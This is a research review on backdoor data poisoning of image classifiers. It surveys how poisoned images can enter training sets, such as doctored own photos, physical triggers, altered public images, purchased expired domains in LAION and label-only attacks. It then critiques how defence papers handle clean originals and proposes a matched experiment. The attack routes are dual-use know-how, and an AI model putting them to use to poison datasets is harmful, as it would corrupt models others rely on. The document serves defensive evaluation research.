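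The experiments also don't cover cases where an own-images attacker's photographs differ from the defender's in camera or setting. Such differences might make poisoned images easier to spot with a trusted set, since the images would look unusual even without a trigger. But honest contributors also use different cameras, so a defender who removed everything unlike the trusted set would lose their images too.

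## How poisoned images reach real training sets

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose whether to keep the clean originals in the training set, but in a real collection, whether the originals are there depends on how the attacker's images got in.

| Route | Are the originals in the training set? | Where else could the defender look? |
|---|---|---|
| A contributor doctors its own photographs | No, unless it submits both versions | Nowhere, if it never published them |
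| A contributor photographs a real object as the trigger | No exact original exists | Other photographs of the same person or thing |
| A contributor doctors public images | Yes, if the defender also collected them | The web, or the official release of the dataset |
| Someone alters stored or web-hosted images in place | Usually not | Backups and earlier downloads |
| An annotator changes only the labels | The images themselves are unaltered | A second opinion on the label |

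### Contributors who doctor their own photographs

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's training set and can only add a few images to it. Chen, Liu and colleagues divided about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people into three sets with no frames in common: one for training, one for making poisoned images and one for testing. Pasting sunglasses onto 57 faces from the second set was enough for an attack success rate of about 90%. The training set did not contain the exact original of any poisoned image.

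The training set may well have contained near-copies of the originals, though. The frames come from YouTube videos, and the full collection has only about two videos per person (3,425 videos of 1,595 people). Neighbouring frames of a video look almost the same. The split keeps individual frames apart, but with so few videos per person, keeping whole videos apart as well would have been difficult. A poisoned frame could therefore have had a near-copy in the training set, labelled with the person's real name, which would not happen if the attacker used private photographs.

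Attacks may be weaker when attackers use their own pictures. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios*, poisoned a CIFAR-10 training set with images from ImageNet and tested the attack on CIFAR-10. The success rate fell as the share of poisoned images from ImageNet grew. It also fell when the attacker could poison fewer images or draw them from fewer classes. Li and colleagues attribute this to the network associating the target class partly with the trigger and partly with the ordinary content of the poisoned images. If the triggered test images have different content, only the trigger links them to the target class.

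This fits the linear argument from Wang and colleagues. An original with its correct label makes the network less likely to rely on the ordinary content, and an own-images attacker doesn't supply one. But Li and colleagues did not compare sets with and without originals. The loss of strength is also not inevitable, since the attacks they went on to design using CLIP were in some settings more than twice as successful as existing ones.

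*Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the source of the "Wicked" attacks in the SAGE experiments, restricts the attacker further. The attacker supplies images for only one class, such as a plant species that grows in one region, and sees no data from the other classes. It adds the trigger to some of its images, keeps their correct label and sends the rest unaltered. The defender therefore receives clean images from the same supplier, but not the originals of the poisoned ones. The clean images may be poor substitutes for those originals, because the attacker uses a public pretrained network to find and poison the images least like the rest of the class, which are hard to learn without the trigger.

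He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, also select images carefully, including when the attacker controls only part of the data. They choose images to which a substitute network gives about equal probabilities for the true class and the target class. A network not trained on such an original might give the target class a probability of around 0.5. In the worked example from the analysis of Xiang and colleagues' objective, that probability made the gain at the true trigger about 15% smaller than with the original present. The originals of these images would be more useful to the defender than those of randomly chosen images, though He and colleagues did not test this.

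### Triggers in front of the camera

Some attackers can use unedited photographs in which the trigger is a real object. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, took 535 ordinary photographs of ten volunteers and 2,670 in which they wore one of seven trigger objects, such as sunglasses, a bandana or stickers. No photograph with a trigger has an original that matches it pixel for pixel, and the closest clean image shows the same person in a different pose or light.

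Clean and poisoned images may match even less closely in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), which uses 3,344 clean photographs of ten volunteers and 9,790 with triggers. The researchers took them over two months, indoors and outdoors, in different weather and from different distances. Subtracting a clean photograph of a volunteer from one with a trigger would mostly show differences in the person's pose and surroundings.

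When a quarter of the training images were poisoned, six of the seven objects that Wenger and colleagues used as triggers had attack success rates of 98% to 100% on one network. The seventh, a pair of earrings, reached 69%, probably because the network relied little on the edges of the face. Across the six successful triggers, spectral signatures found 41% to 45% of the poisoned images on average, and activation clustering found 41% to 54%. Removing the images that spectral signatures flagged and retraining lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%.

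Wenger and colleagues attribute the poor detection to real objects activating many of the same neurons as clean faces. The missing originals may have little to do with it, because neither method compares an image with its original. The researchers also trained their network in an unusual way, starting from one pretrained on faces and retraining only its last two layers. Zhang and colleagues found that other detectors can fail under similar conditions.

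A poisoned image can have a clean original even when the trigger is a physical object. Wenger and colleagues also pasted sunglasses and bandanas onto clean photographs and trained networks on the results. Real sunglasses and bandanas then activated the backdoor about as well as pasted ones. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a similar result for networks that locate objects in a scene, with traffic cones as the trigger. Each poisoned image in such an attack has an exact original, which the attacker may have found on the web.

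Chen, Liu and colleagues mixed 20 unedited photographs of friends wearing glasses with up to 180 edited video frames, then tested the backdoor on a fifth friend whose face was not in the training set. With sunglasses as the trigger, 40 poisoned images gave a 100% success rate for some friends, but for others the rate stayed below 100% even with 200 images. A defender who found the original of one edited frame would know which glasses to look for in the unedited photographs.

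### Altered copies of public images

There are also good reasons to think that a real training set could contain the clean originals of its poisoned images. Downloading and altering public images is less work than taking hundreds of photographs, and an attacker who can only add images to a collection cannot remove the originals.

He et al. describe an attacker who takes a clean public dataset, alters some of its images and uploads the result. If the defender uses only the uploaded version, the training set lacks the originals, but comparing it with the official release would reveal which images were altered. If the defender combines both versions, or collects the same pictures from other websites, the training set also contains the originals.

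Large image collections often contain several copies of the same picture. Webster, Simon and colleagues found roughly 700 million duplicates among two billion captioned web images (*On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, 2023). Earlier counts for smaller collections appear in *Déjà Vu* (2018), *Do we train on test data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019) and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

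| Collection | Share of duplicates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | About a third of all images | Webster and colleagues |
| ImageNet-22k (14.2 million images) | 10.4% of all images | *Déjà Vu* |
| Tiny Images (about 80 million images) | 9.5% of all images | *Déjà Vu* |
| ImageNet-1k | 1% of all images | *Déjà Vu* |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% of test images | Barz and Denzler |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.3% of test images | Barz and Denzler |
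| CIFAR-10, stricter standard | 8% of test images | *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* |

The probability that a particular original is present depends on how much of the web the defender collected and how popular the attacker's chosen picture was, so these figures do not give it. Some of the duplicates are error images that websites returned in place of missing photographs, and these form the largest groups in ImageNet-22k.

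Harmless duplicates also make poisoned pairs harder to find. One flower photograph in ImageNet-22k appears under 72 different labels, partly because people disagreed about the species. Removing repeated web addresses does not remove every duplicate, since *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found copies of the same image at different addresses in the English part of LAION-2B.

Routine de-duplication could destroy the evidence, because it keeps only one image from each group of copies. Suppose a training set contains 500 poisoned images and their originals, and the software keeps one of each pair at random. About 250 poisoned images would remain, without their originals. Tran and colleagues planted backdoors on CIFAR-10 with that many. A defender should therefore look for suspicious pairs before removing duplicates.

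The attacker might also submit the originals deliberately, because they might strengthen the backdoor by making the network rely more on the trigger. They would also make its contribution look ordinary, though other clean images could do the same. In one test by Wenger and colleagues, the attacker supplied ten of 75 classes, and only a quarter of its photographs contained a trigger. Five of the six trigger objects still had success rates of 85% to 100%. Submitting the originals is risky, but the risk is not large if the defender uses only methods such as activation clustering, which do not search for pairs.

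### What near-duplicates reveal about the confidence gap

The CIFAR duplicates also provide some indirect evidence for Xiang and colleagues' argument, which assumes that a network is more confident about originals it trained on than about other originals. Barz and Denzler compared a network's error rate on all test images with its rate on those that had near-copies in the training set.

| Dataset | Error on all test images | Error on test images with near-copies in the training set |
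|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.3% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.1% | 2.9% |

Duplicated pictures may be easier to classify, and an error rate does not measure confidence directly. But the gap is more than four times as large on CIFAR-100, which would be expected if originals matter more when a network generalises less well.

Most of these near-copies had correct labels, so the error rates do not measure the opposite effect, in which a poisoned near-copy pulls the network towards the wrong class.

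### Searching for originals outside the training set

An original that is missing from the training set may still exist somewhere the defender can search. CIFAR-10, for example, is a sample of Tiny Images. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) reports that most images in CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set from the same source, have identical copies in Tiny Images that software can find automatically. A defender with access to Tiny Images could probably recover the 500 car images that Xiang and colleagues deleted.

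For web images, the organisation behind LAION published an index that compares CLIP features to find the pictures in LAION-2B most similar to a given image. Webster and colleagues estimate that one query takes 50 to 100 milliseconds when the index is stored on disk. At that speed, a defender could check 50,500 training images in less than an hour and a half. Checking all two billion images against each other would take three to six years, so Webster and colleagues built a compressed index that finished the comparison in several days.

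A pixel-by-pixel comparison could miss an altered copy, as it could inside the training set. Barz and Denzler compared features from a trained network and then inspected the closest pairs by hand, because a simple cut-off would have flagged too many pairs of different pictures. Researchers searching Tiny Images also found extremely similar pictures that were far apart when compared pixel by pixel, and had to inspect the 100 closest candidates for each test image under two different measures.

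A search cannot find a photograph that its owner never published. The index will return the most similar picture it has, perhaps of another car, and that picture is no more useful than an ordinary trusted image. A missing match is not suspicious in itself, because an honest contributor's new photographs won't have a match either.

Even if the search finds a match, it may be unclear which version came first. A stop sign might have had a real sticker on it that somebody later edited out of the photo. A difference that recurs across many pairs would again be better evidence than a single match.

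### Images that change after collection

Many web-scale datasets are lists of image addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Anyone who gains control of an address can replace the image without changing the list. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured the share of images on expired domains, which others might be able to buy. It was 0.29% for the English part of LAION-2B, 0.71% for LAION-400M and 6.48% for PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010.

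An attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M for about $60. Huang, Erfani and colleagues planted a backdoor in CLIP by poisoning the same share of a much smaller dataset. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains and monitored requests to them without serving any altered images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

A defender who downloads the dataset after the change receives only the new image. The old image may survive in somebody else's earlier download, but it is the clean original of the poisoned image only if the attacker altered the picture that was already there, as it might in a clean-label attack. The attacker cannot edit the captions, so to pair a triggered car with a caption about a truck, it has to take over an address that once held a picture of a truck. Comparing the old and new files would then reveal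 the replacement but not the trigger, because one shows a truck and the other a car.

A defender can detect a replaced image without having the original if the dataset's maintainers published its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file. But websites often change images for harmless reasons, such as saving space. Carlini and colleagues compared CLIP features from the original release of LAION-400M with those from two later downloads, and found 175 million and 183 million altered images, more than 40% of the dataset in each case. Rejecting every file with a changed hash would discard all of these, along with images whose changes were too small to affect the features.

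An insider who alters files on the defender's own servers creates much the same situation, with backups taking the place of earlier downloads.

### Attacks without a label conflict or an altered image

In a clean-label attack, a poisoned image has the same label as its clean original, so there is no label conflict to find even when the originals are present. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, first tried adding a trigger to correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, but this mostly failed. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the target class, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network could recognise a bird, for example, without the trigger, so training did little to make it rely on the trigger.

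They then made the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. With one method, 75 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 50% on half the classes. The changes were small, at most about 5 steps out of 255 for a typical colour value, so a search for near-duplicates might still pair these images with their originals.

Each difference would then contain a change specific to that image and the trigger shared by all of them. Averaging the differences over many pairs should leave mostly the trigger. This would be harder with Turner and colleagues' other method, which redraws each image with a generative network and changes it much more.

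A label-only attack leaves the training images unaltered. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) considers a company that collects its own images and pays outsiders to label them. The attacker gives the target label to all images that share some natural feature, such as having been taken on a cloudy day. Here the correct label takes the place of the clean original, and the defender can get it by asking a second annotator, which is much easier than getting an unpublished photograph.

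Dey and Islam reproduced a label-only attack in which the network classified 99.7% of truck images with the trigger as deer. No training image contained the trigger, so a defence that subtracts an estimated trigger from the training images would have nothing to remove.

### How common the routes are

No one seems to have measured how often attackers use each route. The evidence on expired domains and duplicated images shows only what an attacker could do. Carlini and colleagues looked for a real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, but knew of none when they wrote their 2023 paper.

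They searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They had the original files for CC3M, a dataset of about three million images, so they compared the current images with the originals. Among domains hosting more than ten images, they found one that had changed in this way, and it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. They also inspected a few thousand domains from LAION-400M and found nothing malicious.

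This search could detect only attacks that replaced existing images. A contributor who uploads doctored versions of private photographs doesn't change any earlier file, so a comparison with old copies would reveal nothing. Because this kind of audit is least likely to find such attacks, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that they are rare.

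## How published evaluations treat the originals, and a test that would isolate their effect

A real attacker may or may not leave the clean originals in the training set. Some researchers who simulate attacks keep the originals, some delete them, and many don't say which they did.

### Attacks that leave the originals in

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced one of the two attacks that defence papers still use most. They added altered, relabelled copies of randomly chosen training images to the training set. On MNIST, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in one corner. In each of the 90 single-pixel attacks, one for every ordered pair of digits, the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of triggered test images, and its error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

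Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies of images to the training set, so the originals stayed in it. They don't discuss this, and it hardly matters in their scenario, where a user outsources the training to an attacker who poisons the data, trains the network and returns it. The user tests the network on other images and never sees the poisoned set, so nobody searches it for pairs of an original and its copy.

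Chen and colleagues borrowed the construction for activation clustering, where the defender does see the training set. The method separated their poisoned images from the real ones more than 99% of the time. Xiang and colleagues deleted the originals and got much worse results from the same method on CIFAR-10.

The originals may not explain the difference, because the two groups also used different pictures, networks and triggers. The traffic signs in Chen and colleagues' experiments came from video, so deleting the originals would probably have left neighbouring frames that look almost the same.

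Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, used a different construction from the three described at the start. Their poisoned images replace pictures from the target class, and the originals stay in the source class. If copies of 500 cars were poisoned and labelled as trucks, the set would contain 5,000 clean cars, 4,500 real trucks and 500 poisoned images, so each label would keep its 5,000 images. Truong and colleagues state explicitly that the originals remain, and explain that they wanted to rule out effects of changing class sizes.

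An outside contributor could not do this, because it requires deleting 500 real truck images. It suits the scenario in the paper, where someone tampers with a public dataset before releasing it. The paper tests changes to the training method and further training on clean data, but no method of finding poisoned images.

### What the formulas imply and what the code does

Other papers define the poisoned set with a formula. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) proposes a defence that groups the activations under each label by density. It subtracts the average activation of some trusted images from the centre of each group, then adds the difference to the activations of trusted images from other classes. If most of those images switch to the group's label, the defender treats the group as poisoned.

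Guo and colleagues define the poisoned set as the union of the whole clean set and the poisoned images. In their notation, every class except the target keeps exactly the images it had. If the attacker takes the images to poison from that clean set, all the originals remain in the poisoned set.

The experiments may not always have followed the formula, though. Guo and colleagues poison up to 55% of the images with the target label, and their MNIST tests include a clean-label attack. They report 6,000 images per digit. Keeping all 6,000 and adding poisoned copies until these make up 55% would take 7,333 copies. That is more than one per original, and with a fixed trigger, any second copy of an image would exactly duplicate the first. Altering 3,300 of the 6,000 images in place would reach 55% without duplicates. The clean-label runs at the highest rates may therefore have used replacement,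 duplicates or images from elsewhere. The code that built the files could show which.

*Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a formula that subtracts the selected images from the clean set before adding the poisoned versions, so the originals are absent. The paper's attacks use the default settings of a public code library, whose documentation shows how the library builds a poisoned set.

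BackdoorBench's tutorial *Build Your Own Backdoor Dataset* includes the code that poisons the training set. The code wraps the clean dataset and keeps an array that marks which images to poison. For each marked image, it adds the trigger, changes the label and stores the result under the image's existing index. During training, that index returns the stored version, while unmarked indices return clean images. Poisoned images therefore replace their originals, and CIFAR-10 stays at 50,000 images. A second tutorial, *Build Your Own Backdoor Attack*, shows how to choose the images by rate or by number and pass them to this code.

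That is the library's default, but some attacks in BackdoorBench poison each batch during training and leave no fixed poisoned set. If such an attack picks different images each time, the network trains on the same photograph with the trigger in one epoch and without it in another. But those attackers control the training, so cleansing the data beforehand would not stop them.

Three other descriptions fit more than one way of building the training set. Tran and colleagues describe adding 500 mislabelled, poisoned images to the 5,000 real images in the target class. The target class would have the same counts whether they copied the 500 images from the source class or moved them, and they don't say what remained in the source class.

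Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, ran 122,236 experiments on repairing backdoored networks. They describe the poisoned training set as a clean set combined with a backdoor set, but don't say whether the clean set includes the originals of the backdoor images. Their defender receives a trained network and never sees the poisoned images, so the originals could affect the results only by changing what the network learned.

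Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, stamped a white square onto randomly selected images and changed their labels. Their wording suggests that they altered the images in place, but they don't say so explicitly.

| Work | Year | How the poisoned set is built | Originals present? | Does the text say so? | Tests cleansing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
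| Gu and colleagues | 2017 | Altered copies added | Yes | Only through the description of the attack | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 2018 | Altered copies added | Yes | Only through the description of the attack | Yes |
| Tran and colleagues | 2018 | Mislabelled images added to the target class | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Truong and colleagues | 2020 | Altered copies replace target-class images | Yes | Yes, with a reason | No |
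| Xiang and colleagues | 2020 | Altered images replace their originals | No | Yes, with a reason | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | 2023 | Union of the clean set and the poisoned images | Yes, by the formula | Only through the formula | Yes |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | 2024 | Altered images replace their originals | No | Only through the formula | Yes |
| Dunnett and colleagues | 2024 | Clean and backdoor sets combined | Unclear | No | No |
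| Khan and Abusaqer | 2026 | Selected images stamped and relabelled | Probably not | No | No |
| BackdoorBench (default code) | Undated | Altered images replace their originals | No | Only through the code | Library for running tests |

None of the papers compared here runs the same attack with and without the originals. Comparing results across papers can't isolate the originals' effect either, because the papers also differ in data, networks and triggers.

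The evaluations define the poisoning rate differently. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 10% means 500 poisoned images for Truong and colleagues, who count the share of the target class that they replace. It means 556 for Guo and colleagues, who count the share of target-labelled images that are poisoned after the attack, and 5,000 for Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, who divide the number of poisoned images by the size of the whole clean set. Dunnett and colleagues divide it by the number of clean images in the training set after the attack, so 10% means 5,000 if the originals stay and 4,545 if they are removed.

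### A review of 183 defence papers

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers test backdoor defences. They collected papers from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, added two widely used defences published elsewhere, and read all 183 papers by hand. For each paper they recorded the datasets, networks, attacks, poisoning rates and measures of success. They also recorded what the defender knows, what data it can use and whether the paper tested the defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

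None of the fields they list covers whether the originals stayed in the training set, so readers can't tell from their spreadsheet how many of the 183 papers used each setting. In their definition of an attack, the attacker adds a trigger to part of the training data, but they don't specify what happens to the unaltered images.

More than 73% of the defences in the review were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. This explains why the question has been easy to miss, since the earlier results suggest that CIFAR-10 is probably a poor dataset for detecting an effect of the originals.

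Most of the attacks used wrong labels and visible triggers, and few papers tested clean-label attacks. The originals should make clean-label attacks harder to detect for defences that subtract an estimated trigger. With so few clean-label tests, published results would not show this effect.

Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of defences had been tested against adaptive attackers (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences), although their introduction says researchers almost never run such tests. Adaptive attackers in these papers generally redesign the attack to evade the defence, and the review doesn't record whether any of them could choose to withhold or submit the originals.

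Assumptions about defenders also vary. Nearly 60% of the defences start from a finished network, and about a third act during training. Fewer than 5% act before training or combine several stages, although the boundaries are loose. For instance, Abad and colleagues class spectral signatures as a defence during training because the defender has to train a network first. A defender who receives only a finished network has no training set in which to find a poisoned image and its clean original.

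Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments. In one, they repeated the BadNets attack ten times on CIFAR-100, with 0.5% of the images poisoned. Accuracy on clean images was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. If the attack were run only once with the originals and once without them, the success rates could easily differ by chance.

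### Two training sets that differ only in the originals

The simplest comparison would be to train one network on the clean set plus 500 altered cars, and another on the same data without the 500 originals. The poisoning rate hardly changes, from 0.99% to 1%, but the second network trains on a tenth fewer clean cars.

That could affect detection by itself. A network trained on fewer cars will probably recognise new cars slightly less well. It would then classify a poisoned image as a car less confidently after the trigger is subtracted, and methods that compare neighbours would find slightly fewer cars nearby. If detection worked better on the first set, the experimenter could not tell whether the originals had helped or whether any 500 extra cars would have done the same.

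A matched test avoids this by replacing the originals with other cars. The experimenter divides the 5,000 cars at random into three groups:

- C, 4,000 cars that appear in every training set
- H, 500 cars from which the attacker makes poisoned images
- H′, 500 other cars

Let P be the poisoned versions of H, labelled "truck", and R the 45,000 images from the other nine classes. The two training sets are then

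originals present: R ∪ C ∪ H ∪ P

originals absent: R ∪ C ∪ H′ ∪ P

Each training set has 50,000 images, including 4,500 clean cars, 5,000 real trucks and the same 500 poisoned images. The poisoned images make up 1% of each set and one in eleven of the images labelled "truck". The sets differ only in 500 of their clean cars, so comparing them measures the effect of including the originals rather than other cars.

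H and H′ could still differ by luck, for example if H contained more cars photographed from odd angles. The experimenter can cancel this by also poisoning H′. Let y(A, B) be the result, such as the true positive rate, when the attacker poisons group A and the training set contains group B as clean images. The effect of the originals is then

½ [y(H, H) + y(H′, H′)] − ½ [y(H, H′) + y(H′, H)]

Each group appears once as poisoned images and once as clean images in both terms of the subtraction. If H is easier to detect when poisoned, or more useful when clean, that advantage adds the same amount to both terms and cancels. Using a new random split for each repetition guards against a result that depends on one unusual pair of groups.

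A near-copy in C or H′ of a picture in H could spoil the match, because the originals would not really be absent. The experimenter should find near-copies beforehand and keep each set of them in one group. With video, this means splitting by recording rather than by frame.

Second, some attackers select images by a rule, such as choosing cars that are hard for a network to classify. The experimenter should then select 1,000 cars by the same rule and divide them at random into H and H′. Otherwise, the test would compare difficult originals with ordinary replacements and again mix two effects.

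The same design works for a clean-label attack. In this case all three groups are images of trucks, and the poisoned images keep the label "truck". Both training sets then have 5,000 images with that label, 500 of them poisoned. If the earlier analysis is right, the originals should make trigger subtraction less effective against the clean-label attack and more effective against the dirty-label one.

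### What to measure

In every run, the experimenter should measure the attack success rate before cleansing, because the originals may change the strength of the attack as well as the chance of finding it. After cleansing, they should report the true positive rate and two false positive rates, one for all clean images and one for clean images with the target label. Each defence should use the same settings on both training sets.

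A third false positive rate, computed only on the 500 clean car images that differ between the sets, would show whether a defence discards the originals along with their poisoned copies. A rule based only on the nearest neighbour might do this. Discarding the originals would hardly change the overall false positive rate, since they make up only about 1% of the clean images.

The experimenter then retrains the network and measures accuracy and attack success again. The originals can also affect this step, because even if 30 poisoned images escape in each set, the retrained network may learn the trigger more strongly where their originals remain. A second retraining that leaves out both H and H′ would separate the two effects, because both networks would learn from the same clean images, apart from any that the defence removed. Differences in attack success would come mainly from which poisoned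 images escaped.

The networks trained before cleansing can also be used to directly measure the confidence gap that Xiang and colleagues' argument depends on. When the attacker poisons H, the groups appear in the two networks' training sets as follows.

| Group | Network trained with the originals | Network trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| H | Has seen the clean images and their poisoned copies | Has seen only the poisoned copies |
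| H′ | Has seen neither | Has seen only the clean images |

The gap is the difference between the two networks' average confidence that the images in H are cars. The table can also be used to measure the opposite effect, in which a poisoned copy makes the network less confident about its missing original. The experimenter compares the second network's confidence on H with the first network's confidence on H′. Neither network has seen the clean images it is tested on, but the second has seen triggered copies of those in H, labelled "truck".

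Measuring how strongly each network reacts to the trigger would also help. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues do this by adding the trigger to clean images and recording how much each neuron's activation changes. Across various attacks and poisoning rates, the average change for the two most affected neurons has a correlation of 0.71 with the performance of several detectors. Part of this correlation may come from the poisoning rate, which could strengthen the backdoor and help the detectors separately.

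Their second result is harder to explain that way. They kept the same data but trained the network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. This made the most trigger-sensitive neurons react more strongly. Combined with rescaled activations, this training method raised the true positive rates of existing detectors by 34.38% on average.

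Wang and colleagues' linear argument suggests that the originals also make a network rely more on the trigger. If so, the originals could help even detectors that never compare an image with its original. The matched test would show whether the network's reaction to the trigger and the detector's true positive rate rise together.

### Runs, costs and a cheap pilot

The number of repetitions needed depends on how much the results vary. If the estimated effect on the true positive rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across random splits, about 25 splits would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±2 points. Each split needs four runs, so the total is about 100 runs.

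A hundred runs of training, trigger search and retraining with Xiang and colleagues' defence and wide network would take about ten days on the machine they used. Faster detectors that need the same kind of network could reuse these trained networks.

CIFAR-10 alone would not be enough, because Xiang and colleagues' defence already does very well there without the originals. A smaller class or a weaker trigger would leave more room for the originals to change the result. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, which could be split into 400 common images, 50 to poison and 50 replacements.

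A pilot could use much less compute. Khan and Abusaqer trained linear models on 8,000 MNIST images, and their attacks succeeded at least 96.67% of the time. A linear model's weights directly show how much the trigger contributes to the target class, so measuring that contribution doesn't require a detector.

With MNIST, replacing pixels with a trigger also has the same effect as adding a fixed pattern, because the corner where Gu and colleagues put their triggers is always dark, as they checked. Wang and colleagues' argument covers this kind of trigger, although it assumes a margin that a linear model may not achieve on every handwritten digit. The pilot could still show whether the trigger's contribution grows when the originals are present.

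### Adding pictures from another source

In both training sets so far, the poisoned cars come from the same collection as the clean ones. A third set would test an own-images attacker more realistically. It would keep the clean images R ∪ C ∪ H′ and replace P with 500 triggered cars from another camera or dataset, again labelled "truck". For CIFAR-10, the experimenter could take the cars from STL-10 and shrink them to CIFAR-10's image size.

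The right comparison is with the set that lacks the originals, because the clean images are the same in both. Any difference then comes from the attacker's choice of pictures. That choice might affect the attack as well as its detection, since Li and colleagues found that poisoning CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures weakened the backdoor.

The test could also overstate how well the defence works. Shrunken photographs may have a characteristic blur, and if all 500 outside pictures are poisoned, a detector can find them by the blur alone. A further version of the test could replace 500 of the real trucks with clean trucks from STL-10. Half of the outside pictures labelled "truck" would then be harmless, and the false positive rate on those trucks would show how often the defence flags clean pictures because they come from a different source.

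### Objections to the test

Researchers with little data may not want to set any aside. Each training set in the matched test leaves out 500 cars, or 10% of the class. Truong and colleagues used 4,242 flower photographs in five classes, and a similar loss there could lower accuracy noticeably. But both sets lose the same number of pictures, so the comparison remains fair, and the groups change with every split, so no picture is permanently excluded. Researchers can still use all their pictures to train the network they intend to deploy.

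A stronger objection is that pictures taken out of CIFAR-10 still aren't an attacker's private photographs. The first two sets therefore isolate the effect of having the originals, but they don't show how well a defence works against a particular attacker. The outside pictures address that broader question, but they change several things at once. With outside pictures alone, a weak result could be due to either the missing originals or the unfamiliar camera, so the experiment needs both comparisons.

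Some attackers leave the originals in the training set, most obviously those who alter public images that the defender has also collected. An evaluation without the originals could underestimate how well a defence works against these attackers. That is a good reason to test both settings, but it doesn't justify testing only the easier one, where the originals are present. If both are tested, a developer who knows that all its images come from public collections could look up the result that fits its own data.

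It would be fair to object to the computing time if every benchmark had to double in size. The successful experiments by Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days of computing time, and repeating them all with the originals restored would take about as long again. Researchers could instead run their main experiments without the originals and run the matched test on one or two attacks. Returning some of the originals as extra images should need only a small change to BackdoorBench's code, which already keeps the clean dataset alongside the poisoned one.

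### Which result should support a security claim

An attacker who poisons their own images can choose whether to submit the clean originals as well. If a defence finds 99% of poisoned images with the originals present and 80% without them, the attacker can lower detection to 80% by withholding the originals. A claim of security against this attacker should therefore use the lower figure.

Against dirty-label attacks, defences will probably score lower on the set without the originals, so that set is the sensible default for papers that can test only one setting. The reverse could hold for clean-label attacks on defences that subtract the trigger, or for defences whose self-supervised training pushes an original and its poisoned copy apart. Researchers should test which setting is harder for each pair of defence and attack. They should compare attack success after retraining as well as true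 positive rates, because a defence might find more poisoned images with the originals present and still leave a stronger backdoor.

Even a paper that tests only one setting can state in a sentence or two how the training set was built, how many images each label contains and whether the originals remain. This would have resolved most of the unclear entries in the table above.
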